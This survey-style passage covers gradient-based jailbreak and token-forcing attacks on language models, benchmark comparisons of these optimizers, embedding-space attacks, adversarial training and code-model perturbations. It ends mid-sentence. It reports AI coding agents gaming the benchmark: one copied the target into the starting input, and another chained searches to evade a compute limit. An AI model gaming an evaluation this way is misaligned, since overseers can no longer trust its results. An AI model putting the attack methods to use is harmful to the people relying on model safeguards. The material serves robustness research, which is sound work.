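GCG was the main baseline for both PGD and ADC in 2024, and the tests used chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Geisler and colleagues tested PGD on a single A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. After 60 seconds per prompt on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, PGD had succeeded on 87% of 100 prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. They reported that, across their experiments, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time.

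Several details favoured PGD in this comparison. It ran on 25 prompts in parallel, and the reported time is the total divided by the number of prompts. GCG ran with smaller batches than usual because of the memory limit. Geisler and colleagues also tried 128 PGD configurations on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts, and describe no similar tuning for GCG. The 87% therefore comes from the model used for tuning, and the four-point lead over GCG is small. The larger lead over GBDA is more convincing, because GBDA was tuned about as much as PGD.

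Hu and colleagues compared ADC and GCG at closer to equal compute. They allowed ADC 93% of GCG's maximum number of model runs and timed both on one A100. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of 520 requests in an average of 11.1 minutes, compared with 53.8% in 20.6 minutes for GCG.

They also tested exact token forcing on 574 strings, which is a clearer test of the search because no classifier has to judge the reply. ADC+ ran ADC first and, if that failed, passed its best tokens to GCG for a short final search. The maximum compute for ADC+ was 67% of GCG's.

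| Strings forced exactly, and average time | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 41.3%, 18.8 min | 32.6%, 21.5 min | 75.4%, 13.9 min |
| Vicuna | 90.6%, 5.8 min | 99.0%, 3.2 min | 100.0%, 2.0 min |
| Zephyr | 52.4%, 13.7 min | 92.9%, 7.1 min | 98.4%, 4.8 min |

ADC alone was slower and less successful than GCG on Llama-2, but combining the two methods did far better than either. Hu and colleagues explain that ADC slows down once the loss is low. A relaxation may therefore be good at finding a promising region, while swapping real tokens works better for the last few corrections.

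In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) reported that a Gumbel-softmax variant gave a 33-fold speed-up over GCG in running time on the same hardware, but they did not match compute. Such speed-up claims do not establish how the methods rank today. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared methods at equal compute, PEZ and GBDA trailed most of the others.

### Does gradual sparsity save the gains?

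The usual objection to relaxation is that the final rounding loses what the optimization gained. Hu and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded freely optimized token mixtures, because most spread their weight over many tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding an optimized embedding to the nearest tokens typically returned the loss to its pre-search level. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also objects that optimized embeddings for image prompts often match no valid token.

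In their work on ADC, Hu and colleagues argue that rounding does little damage if the mixtures are already close to single tokens. They tested this by fixing the number of tokens per position instead of reducing it gradually.

| Success rate (%) | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 token per position | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| Always 2 tokens | 98.8 | 62.3 |
| Always 3 tokens | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradual reduction | 99.8 | 96.2 |

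On Llama-2, allowing three tokens throughout never worked, probably because the mixtures stopped working once they were rounded to real tokens. Allowing only one also did badly, which suggests that mixing tokens early in the search helps. Lowering the limit gradually did much better than any fixed limit. On Vicuna it barely beat a fixed limit of two or three, so the benefit depends on the model.

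This is good evidence that gradual sparsity reduces the loss from rounding, but gradual sparsity cannot help where no real input is good. In the earlier example with tokens at −1 and +1 and a loss of $z^2$, both tokens have a loss of 1, however slowly the search approaches them. The restriction also makes the search harder. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD can take many steps without finding a better real prompt, and that real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

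Sparsity may not fully explain the success of PGD and ADC either. Both methods test the rounded prompt after every step, so they can stop at a good real input even if the next mixture would round to a bad one. Neither paper measures how much this contributes.

Results from SODA, which makes the same check, suggest that it could matter a great deal. SODA doesn't limit the number of candidates, and it pulls all its scores back towards zero after each step. This makes the mixtures more even, although a low softmax temperature keeps them fairly sharp. When Skapars and colleagues removed this pull, the share of inputs that SODA recovered fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.

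## Comparisons of optimizers at equal compute

PGD and ADC both beat GCG in the papers that introduced them, but each method's creators also chose the settings and limits for the comparison. Two benchmarks from 2026 are fairer because they tested every method on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. *Claudini* compares 33 published methods on forcing a model to output randomly chosen tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif rank 14 search methods on language models and then on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors that a search engine can compare.

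The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for relaxation. PGD and ADC did as well as GCG on average at forcing random tokens, but the relaxations tested in the other benchmark ranked near the bottom.

### Counting operations

Both benchmarks limit the number of arithmetic operations and estimate this number the same way. For a model with $N$ parameters and a sequence of $n$ tokens, a forward run takes about $2Nn$ operations and a backward run about $4Nn$. Computing a gradient takes one of each, so it uses about as many operations as three forward runs.

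GCG usually computes one gradient and tests 512 swaps per step, which takes as much compute as 515 forward runs. A relaxation that adjusts a single mixture needs only the gradient, so it can take about 170 steps with the compute of one GCG step. ADC normally adjusts 16 mixtures at once, which reduces this to about 11 steps. Comparing the methods at 500 steps each would therefore be very unfair to the relaxation.

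Running time is also a poor measure, because it depends on how efficient the code is. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their version of GCG and a popular one, nanoGCG, for 500 steps each with the same settings. The average final losses were close, at 0.60 and 0.63, but their version took about 60 minutes and nanoGCG took about 149. That factor of 2.5 is larger than ADC's lead over GCG in Hu and colleagues' timings.

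Other comparisons count only the answers that each method checks. *P(Yes)* (2026) compares discrete search with gradient ascent on relaxed inputs, using a model that scores candidate answers to puzzles and similar problems. The best discrete search beat gradient ascent on all four combinations of model and problem set without checking more answers. This count excludes gradient ascent's forward and backward passes on relaxed inputs, so it does not measure each method's total compute. The omission probably favoured gradient ascent.

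### Thirty-three methods on random tokens

In the *Claudini* benchmark, each search has at most 10<sup>17</sup> operations to find a fifteen-token input that makes the model output ten random tokens. The researchers removed features that help only in particular applications, so that every method minimized the same loss. They warn that a method that scores poorly here may still be good at the task it was designed for.

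The loss is $-\log p$ averaged over the ten target tokens. A uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4. The table shows average losses on targets that were not used to develop or tune the methods.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM (a refinement of GCG) | 2.15 | 4.38 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
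| GCG | 1.78 | 5.04 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 1.88 | 6.04 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 7.12 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 0.27 | 4.25 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 8.62 | 4.47 |
| ARCA | 1.28 | 3.75 | 9.51 | 8.72 | 12.26 | 7.11 |
| LLS (a genetic algorithm) | 9.97 | 14.76 | 8.66 | 8.43 | 10.76 | 10.51 |
| GBDA | 7.08 | 13.36 | 12.15 | 11.31 | 11.17 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 3.66 | 17.12 | 10.86 | 12.45 | 11.98 | 11.21 |

I-GCG-LSGM had the lowest average loss of all 33 methods. GCG, PGD and ADC were nearly tied on average, but ADC's results were by far the most uneven of the three. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC came close to forcing the targets, with a loss of 0.27 against GCG's 1.78, and it also beat GCG on Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its loss was 8.62, a full point higher than GCG's, and on Llama-2 it was about 2.5 points higher. Hu and colleagues had also found ADC weaker than GCG at forcing exact strings on Llama-2. ADC's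 average over these five models is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another model.

GBDA and PEZ hardly worked. On Llama-2, both ended with a loss above 10.4, which is worse than if the model had guessed at random. Two other relaxations had the highest average losses in the benchmark (16.48 and 17.77). The results for relaxations therefore ranged from level with GCG to last place.

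Even GCG usually fell far short of forcing the target. Its loss of 4.43 per token corresponds to a probability of about 10<sup>−19</sup> for the whole ten-token sequence. GCG's lead over GBDA on this task mostly reflects a lower loss on failed attempts.

### Fourteen optimizers ranked

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested optimizers on four newer language models with 8 to 26 billion parameters and ranked them only by how far each optimizer lowered the loss. The targets were opening phrases of replies that the models would normally refuse to give. Each model had 15 requests, with three random starting inputs per request, for a total of 180 tasks. Each run could use up to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, roughly what the original version of GCG needed.

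On each task, the optimizer with the lowest loss gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 14. An optimizer's mean rank is its average rank over all tasks. Ranking prevents a few very hard targets from dominating the result, as they could in an average of losses, but it hides the size of the differences. On random tokens, for example, ADC has a slightly higher average loss than GCG, but its loss is lower on three of the five models, so it would have the better mean rank if we ranked the two on each model.

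Some differences in mean rank will be due to chance. The critical difference is the smallest gap that counts as statistically significant:

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of optimizers, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $q$ is a constant from statistical tables, about 3.35 for 14 optimizers at the usual 5% significance level. With 180 tasks, the critical difference is 1.48.

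The top optimizers included GCG and two of its variants, PAL and MAC. PAL, which changes how the search samples candidate swaps, had a mean rank of about 3. MAC, which combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps, had a mean rank of about 3.5, and GCG had one of about 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was just large enough to be significant, but MAC's was not. GBDA, PEZ and two beam-search methods ranked below most of the others. HotFlip, which never compares the true losses of competing swaps, was significantly worse than every other optimizer.

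The test treats all 180 tasks as independent, but three runs on the same request to the same model are likely to have similar results. If we counted each group of three as one task, $N$ would be 60 and the critical difference would be about 2.6, which is more than PAL's lead over GCG. The gap between the best and worst optimizers would still exceed the critical difference.

PAL's lead was also not significant when Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the experiment on four embedding models. The optimizers had to find a 30-token trigger that made a passage's embedding similar to those of a set of search queries. PAL had a mean rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14. The critical difference for the 96 tasks was 2.03, which is larger than any gap between these three.

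The order of the 14 optimizers was otherwise much the same as on the language models. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.94, which means that a typical optimizer moved up or down by one or two places. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one kind of model or loss.

A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Ben-Tov and Sharif later added an optimizer that combines PAL and MAC, and it ranked first on the embedding models, though its lead was not significant. PAL's mean rank on these models changed from 2.31 to 2.94, even though PAL itself had not changed.

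### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

The two benchmarks' results differ mostly because Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test PGD or ADC. Their only relaxations were GBDA and PEZ, which also did badly in *Claudini*. In both benchmarks, MAC did better than GCG, and GCG did much better than GBDA and PEZ.

The difference in budgets is unlikely to matter much. When Ben-Tov and Sharif recalculated their ranking at 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the limit used for random tokens, its correlation with the full-budget ranking was 0.98. The correlation was 0.91 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations and 0.58 at 10<sup>16</sup>. PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget. The beam-search methods did relatively better at small budgets because they lower the loss quickly and then stop improving. Some finish by design before using a tenth of the full budget.

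It is unclear how PGD and ADC would have done on the other benchmark, because it used different models and its targets were ordinary phrases, which are much easier to force than random tokens. ADC's performance on a new model is especially hard to predict because its loss was 0.27 on one model and 8.62 on another.

GBDA and PEZ, the standard examples of relaxation for several years, may have done badly because, unlike PGD and ADC, neither gradually pushes its relaxed inputs towards real tokens during the search. Their poor results therefore may not extend to relaxation methods in general.

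### A search without gradients that matches GCG

The benchmarks also seem to give conflicting evidence on whether a search needs gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif included RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it chooses candidate swaps at random. On the language models, RAL had a mean rank of about 5, not significantly different from GCG's 4.5.

RAL can perform as well as GCG because it takes more steps with the same compute. It tests only 32 swaps per step and computes no gradient, so it can take about 16 steps with the compute GCG uses for one. The many small improvements RAL finds by chance can add up to as much as one improvement GCG picks from a shortlist of 512.

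The gradient may still help despite this tie. PAL, which has the gradient, ranked about two places above RAL, a significant difference. PAL also tests four times as many swaps per step, so the gradient may not be the only reason. Still, RAL's tie with GCG fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gradients rank swaps little better than chance.

PAL and MAC also test fewer swaps per step than GCG. PAL tests 128 and MAC tests 256, while GCG tests 512, so for the same number of operations PAL can take about four times as many steps as GCG, and MAC about twice as many. Part of their lead may come from this change alone, which any GCG user could make.

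In *Claudini*, by contrast, the best method classed as gradient-free was LLS, whose average loss of 10.51 was much worse than GCG's 4.43. The random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues used successfully elsewhere scored 12.33, but the benchmark had removed its hand-written prompt and starting inputs. RAL was not among the 33 methods. It may be a better search than these, or blind search may work better when the target is an ordinary phrase. Only testing RAL on random-token targets would settle this.

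RAL's result is encouraging for testers without access to a model's weights. However, RAL needs the probability the model assigns to the target, which the text of a reply doesn't provide. It may also be slower in practice than its operation count suggests, because a GPU often handles one large batch more efficiently than many small ones.

### Tuning can help one model and hurt another

All the results so far come from largely untuned methods. *Claudini* also tuned 25 of the methods on Qwen-2.5-7B using Optuna, an automatic tuning program, with 100 trials for each, and tested the 12 best on new targets. The table shows three of the tuned methods and two optimizers that an AI agent wrote.

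| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, tuned | 1.86 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 1.68 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 5.32 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | 1.27 | 7.02 | 10.89 | 5.74 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Agent-written, version 53 | 0.67 | 3.30 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.85 |
| Agent-written, version 82 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

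Tuning lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on every other model. On Llama-2, the loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89, slightly worse than random guessing. ADC's average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03, so someone who tuned it on one model and used it on the others would have done better with the original settings.

The same tuning improved GCG on all five models and lowered its average from 4.43 to 3.26, almost equal to the 3.23 of I-GCG-LSGM, the best of the 33 methods before tuning. GCG is the usual baseline for new methods, so much of their reported progress could come from comparing them with an untuned GCG. The researchers urge inventors to compare new methods with tuned versions of old ones.

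Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 optimizers, mostly using settings from the original papers, and note that they did not tune the methods for each model. Some of the optimizers may therefore have ranked low because their published settings did not suit these tasks.

### Optimizers written by AI agents

*Claudini* gave AI coding agents the code for the 33 existing methods and a test program with a fixed compute limit, and asked them to write something better. In the run on random tokens, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and developed 124 versions on Qwen-2.5-7B.

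Versions 53 and 82, both based on ADC, had the lowest average loss, 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. A separate agent using Kimi K2.6 also settled on an optimizer based on ADC. Its best version had a test loss of 0.24 on Qwen, about the same as version 82's 0.26 in that comparison. Agents using GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did less well. The best permitted version from GPT-5.5 had a test loss of 2.10, slightly better than the 2.45 of a tuned I-GCG-LSGM, and the best from GLM-5.1 had a test loss of 3.64.

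The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among these optimizers. The agents mostly combined published ideas and then tuned the settings, though some also added ways to escape when a search got stuck. ADC seems to have had much room for improvement beyond what automatic tuning alone achieved.

The gains carried over to some other models. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which were not used in development, version 53 had an average loss of 0.54. The best older method on these models was untuned ADC, with an average loss of 1.42.

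On Llama-2, however, version 53 was no better than GCG with its usual settings, and a tuned GCG had the lowest loss of any method. On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC had the lowest loss. No method was best on all five models, so a tester who relies on a single search may pick one that is weak on the model being tested.

### The target in the starting input

The GPT-5.5 agent also found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts. The ten-token target fits in the fifteen-token input, so the agent put the target into the starting input and got a test loss of only 0.04 on Qwen.

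This probably works because language models easily repeat text already in their context. A loss of 0.04 per token gives the whole sequence a probability of about 67%. That is above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token is certain to produce the target.

The researchers left this version out of the main comparison because it does not improve the search itself, and they told the agent to try something else. But it happened to show that inputs with a loss near zero existed on Qwen, where the best of the 33 untuned methods stopped at about 4. Those methods' high losses were therefore due to weak searches, not to a model that was hard to steer.

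The searches may have missed these solutions because a copy of the target is many swaps away from a random starting input, and a partial copy may not lower the loss enough for the search to continue towards a complete one. Jones and colleagues had prevented copying in their tests by banning prompts that shared tokens with the target. Under that rule, copying could not have been used to find how low the loss could go.

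The starting input also matters when the answer is unknown. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that have the same effect on a model as a hidden original. GPT-4's guesses at the original were about as good as the prompts that GCG found from a random start. Starting GCG from those guesses produced much better prompts than either method alone.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found something similar when searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. GCG's success depended strongly on the starting text, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. They now use a beam search to find several good starting texts first. A failed search from a single random start is therefore weak evidence that no solution exists.

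An agent can also use the starting input to get around a compute limit. In another run of the *Claudini* project, Claude ran out of real improvements and began starting each search from the best input found by the previous one. Each search stayed within its limit, but together they used far more compute. The loss on the training targets fell sharply, with no matching improvement on new targets. A fair comparison therefore has to include the compute used to find the starting input.

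### Does a low loss predict the behaviour?

Both benchmarks score methods by loss, but a tester wants to know whether the model shows the behaviour. To check whether the loss rankings reflect behaviour, Ben-Tov and Sharif had the models reply to the inputs each optimizer found. Optimizers that ranked better also produced replies closer to the target phrase, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation with a separate score for the behaviour itself was 0.90.

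On the embedding models, the ranking of optimizers by loss correlated with how often the altered passage appeared among the first ten search results. The correlation was 0.96 for the queries used during optimization and 0.95 for held-out queries. Loss is therefore a good guide to choosing an optimizer for these tasks.

Loss is a less reliable guide for a single input, because these correlations are between averages over many runs. When Straznickas and colleagues forced strings in the trojan challenge, they found that one unlikely token can spoil an output even when the total loss is low. At the high losses common in the random-token benchmark, a large improvement may also make no visible difference, since in practice a model won't produce a sequence whether its probability is 10<sup>−48</sup> or 10<sup>−19</sup>.

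The link is even weaker when the loss is only a proxy for what the tester wants, as it was when Williams and colleagues recovered prompts from images. The shortcut of putting the target in the starting input had the lowest loss on random tokens, but it did worse than a tuned older method when *Claudini* tested it on a different kind of task.

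## Attacks that stay in embedding space

Every method in the two benchmarks had to finish with real tokens. In an embedding-space attack, the tester feeds optimized vectors directly into the model without looking for matching tokens. This avoids the discretization gap and makes the search much easier, but there may be no text with the same effect.

Free vectors give far more control than tokens do. A model that always picks the most likely next token has one fixed output for each input, so with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one-token inputs can produce at most 32,000 outputs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a single optimized vector to force strings of 150 random characters, and succeeded with all five strings they tried. There are about 10<sup>296</sup> such strings, so one-token inputs can produce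 almost none of them. Ten vectors were enough to force 400 random characters. There are about 10<sup>789</sup> strings of that length but only about 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token inputs. A longer token input could still produce such a string, for example by asking the model to repeat it.

The vectors also appear to be specific to one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared eight language models in groups whose embeddings had the same length. Vectors optimized on one model did not seem to work on the others in its group, although optimized text often carries over between models.

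*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* reports that rounding the vectors to tokens usually fails because the nearest token is often further away than a vector can move before the attack stops working.

### Optimized images in 2023

A model that accepts images converts each image into vectors and processes them together with the token embeddings, so a tester can adjust these vectors by gradient descent on the pixels.

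Carlini and colleagues did this with four open models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. They tried to make the model produce a given toxic phrase and succeeded in 100% of trials, with at most 500 steps per image. They also tried to force such phrases from text-only models, using ARCA and GBDA to choose up to 30 tokens. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for tokens placed before the user's question, and the higher is for tokens placed after it.

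| Success with text (%) | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67–84 | 12–16 |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2–61 | 1–10 |
| Vicuna (trained to avoid toxic output) | 6–8 | 0–1 |

Mini GPT-4 contains a Vicuna model whose weights its developers left unchanged. The text searches had nearly always failed on Vicuna, but the success with images shows that some vectors still triggered these phrases, so safety training had not removed the model's ability to produce them.

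This does not show that any text could do the same, because the vectors from an image need not be close to any token's embedding. The failed text searches do not rule it out either, because both methods did so badly on the brute-force test. The table gives another reason to think the searches were too weak. When the chosen tokens came before the question, ARCA did even worse on LLaMA, which had no safety training, than on Vicuna.

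For a model that accepts images, an optimized image is a real input that a user could upload. Whether the result is reachable is in doubt only when testers use free vectors or images to draw conclusions about text.

### Predicting success with real inputs

Embedding-space attacks take little compute, so they would be useful in evaluation if their success predicted success with real inputs. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether it does on 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They ran six text attacks, including GCG, on 300 harmful requests. The attacks together tried 727 inputs per request, and a request counted as a success if any input worked.

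The six text attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, and the embedding attack took about 5 seconds. Beyer and colleagues also tried two faster tests, which took about a second each. One sent the request unchanged, and the other supplied the opening words of the model's reply.

Sending the request unchanged ranked models from different families best, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the combined text attacks, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. But unchanged requests rarely worked on any but the weakest models, so they were of little use for predicting how often stronger attacks would succeed. Embedding attacks predicted this better. The highest linear correlation that Beyer and colleagues report is 0.87, apparently for embedding attacks.

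Embedding attacks also ranked the models better when there were fewer than 50 requests. If a model complies with 2% of unchanged requests, there is about a 67% chance that a test with 20 requests produces no failures, so several models of different strength can tie at zero. With 300 requests, the chance of no failures is only about 0.2%.

These correlations support using embedding attacks to compare models or choose between versions during training, but they do not show that the attacks give an upper estimate for each model. Many of the 33 models were variants of Llama 3, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

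### Do embedding attacks give an upper estimate?

In theory, free vectors should always do at least as well as text of the same length, because the embeddings of every real input are among the vectors the search can choose. This is guaranteed only if the search finds the best vectors and the tester puts no limit on them.

Without a limit, the estimate may be too high to be useful. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks succeeded almost every time against all the defences it compared, which makes it hard to tell a good defence from a bad one. To weaken the attack, the paper lets it change only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Limiting the distance from the original embeddings instead would have been difficult, because the vectors that succeeded without restriction already had almost the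 same direction and length as the originals.

The result then depends on how the tester sets the limit. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a language model that stores 15 vectors for each token and is trained to follow control signals for chosen concepts. An attack that could change all 15 vectors reduced the model's score for expressing the concept to 28% of its original value. When the attack could change only the input embedding, with the other vectors calculated from it, the model kept 77% of its score, though this test used fewer concepts. The attack on all 15 vectors was still improving when it reached its usual limit of 64 steps.

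Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether attacks on a model's internals can predict and bound the success of attacks that use real inputs. They studied unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, saved eight versions of the model with each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then measured how much each attack raised a model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions.

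Across the 65 models, the success of embedding attacks correlated with the success of the best of five input attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt. Che and colleagues warn against treating this as a formal statistical test, because many of the models came from the same training runs. When four attacks were used to predict worst-case success, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 with input attacks alone to 0.83 when the four could include attacks on the internals.

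The cautious upper estimate came from fine-tuning the model rather than changing its embeddings. The better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The embedding attack had a size limit and could change only a fixed introductory sentence, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply to it.

The predictions were weaker in several further tests:

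- The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private input attack that the rest of the team had not seen. Its success had only a weak correlation with that of embedding attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well as it on 60 of the 65 models.
- On a different test of biological knowledge, most of the attacks on the internals had little predictive value.
- On nine models that other developers had fine-tuned, mostly to refuse harmful requests, there was no clear correlation with the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

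The embedding attack used less compute than GCG here, but the gap was smaller than in Beyer and colleagues' comparison. The embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward runs, while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward and 10 to 50 backward runs. Counting each backward run as two forward runs, GCG used about 3 to 14 times as much compute.

### False alarms

Chen and colleagues argue that free vectors are too powerful for checking whether unlearning has worked. They trained models on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They then applied seven unlearning methods and counted how many optimized vectors it took to force each answer.

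Forcing an answer from Llama 2 took an average of 2.95 vectors after the model was trained on facts about fictional authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning. The original Llama 2, which was never trained on those facts, required 3.07. The differences were not statistically significant, and with more optimization, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. A forced answer is therefore not proof of remaining knowledge, because the attack also works on a model that never learned the facts.

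In this test, the search had the exact answer as its target, so the vectors could contain that answer. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by optimizing one perturbation to work on any question. Such a perturbation cannot easily store a separate answer for each question, so higher accuracy is better evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but it does not show that any text could bring that knowledge out.

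One reply to the objection is that anyone who has a model's weights can bypass its tokens and supply vectors directly, as *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) points out. For an open-weight model, a vector that triggers the behaviour is therefore a real failure, provided the vector does not simply encode the output. But anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, so an evaluation that uses only embedding attacks may underestimate the risk. In Che and colleagues' tests, brief fine-tuning restored much of the removed knowledge in every model that had kept its general abilities.

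Che and colleagues also defend overestimates by pointing out that engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. This makes sense if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm, but the margin can be very large. With the unlearning method that scored best overall, the model's accuracy was 26% before any attack, 28% after the best input attack and 66% after the best attack on its internals. The experiment cannot show whether the estimate was far too high for text inputs or the five input attacks missed a great deal.

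A tester can instead use free vectors to find possible problems and then search for real tokens that cause them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses free vectors to find weaknesses in models that score the steps of a mathematical argument, then repeats the search with a relaxation that it gradually pushes towards real tokens. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 50 optimized tokens raised the average score only from 0.287 to 0.352.

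### Training against perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training uses the inputs on which a model fails as training examples. For language models, finding such inputs with GCG at every training step is very expensive. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use perturbed embeddings instead. For a harmful request $x$ and an unwanted reply $y$, the search looks for the perturbation

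$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ \log p_\theta\big(y \mid \mathbf{e}(x) + \delta\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(x)$ is the request's sequence of embeddings, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\epsilon$ limits how far each embedding can move. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Training then changes the weights so that, with the perturbation in place, a refusal becomes more likely and $y$ less likely. Ordinary conversations in the training data help keep the model useful.

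Each perturbation took 10 forward and 10 backward runs, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward runs for an existing GCG-based method. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that their whole training process needed 299 times fewer runs.

Some of the robustness carried over to attacks that use real tokens. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training against embedding attacks generally made GCG and two other text attacks less successful, although one of the two, which rewrites the request, still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Training one model the same way without perturbations did not make it more robust. The losses under embedding attacks and under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but judging by the reported p-value, this came from only about four versions of one model.

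*MixAT* (2025) tested the method against a wider range of inputs: unchanged requests, GCG and five other text attacks. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded, first with GCG alone and then with at least one of these inputs. The last column is for the paper's own method, which perturbs reworded requests as well as the originals.

| Requests that succeeded (%) | GCG, before training | GCG, embedding training | Any input, before training | Any input, embedding training | Any input, MixAT |
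|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0 | 12.5 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

Training against embedding perturbations worked well against GCG, but for most requests some other input still succeeded. This is probably because small perturbations stay close to the original wording, while a reworded request can be much further away. MixAT covers more of the embedding space by applying its perturbations to real rewordings.

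Some of the robustness came from refusing too much. After embedding training, Zephyr-7B answered only 50.8% of a set of harmless requests, down from 98.8%. With MixAT it answered 74.0%. But Llama-3-8B answered fewer with MixAT (40.0%) than with embedding training (48.4%).

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embedding vectors helps against text attacks. The paper proves an upper bound on the error under attack of a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems. The bound falls as the perturbations in training get larger, and it also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches or shrinks changes to the input. In tests on six real language models, a penalty on uneven stretching improved the balance between robustness and usefulness. However,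 the proof uses continuous vectors as inputs, so it does not cover attackers who can only swap tokens.

The benefit also depends on the task. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore instructions hidden in the data it was processing. Training on a fixed set of text attacks reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%. Six versions of training on embedding-space attacks gave rates between 2.2% and 7.0%, so the paper used text attacks for the rest of its experiments.

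## Code models and edits that preserve what a program does

Tests of code models must convert their results back into real symbols, a step that embedding-space attacks skip. The edited program must also do what the original did, because otherwise the model may be right to change its answer.

Some code models suggest function names, some look for bugs, and the newest act as agents that repair whole projects. If a model's answer changes because somebody renamed a variable, the model was relying on wording that doesn't affect what the program does.

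### Two permitted edits

This Python function adds 20% tax to a price:

```python
def add_tax(price):
    total = price * 1.2
    return total
```

A tester could rename `total` to `result` and insert a line that never runs:

```python
def add_tax(price):
    if False: unused = 0
    result = price * 1.2
    return result
```

Both versions return the same number for every price.

The search has to decide where to edit and what to put there. We call each place that can be edited a site. This function has at least four sites: the two names `price` and `total`, and the two points in the body where a new line could go. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, there are 40,000 ways to edit one site and about 600 million ways to edit two.

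### Optimizing the site and the token

Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, turned these two decisions into two sets of variables. For each site $i$, $z_i$ is 1 if the search edits the site and 0 if it leaves the site alone. The one-hot vector $u_i$ picks the replacement token. If $p_i$ is the one-hot vector of the original token, the edited program has

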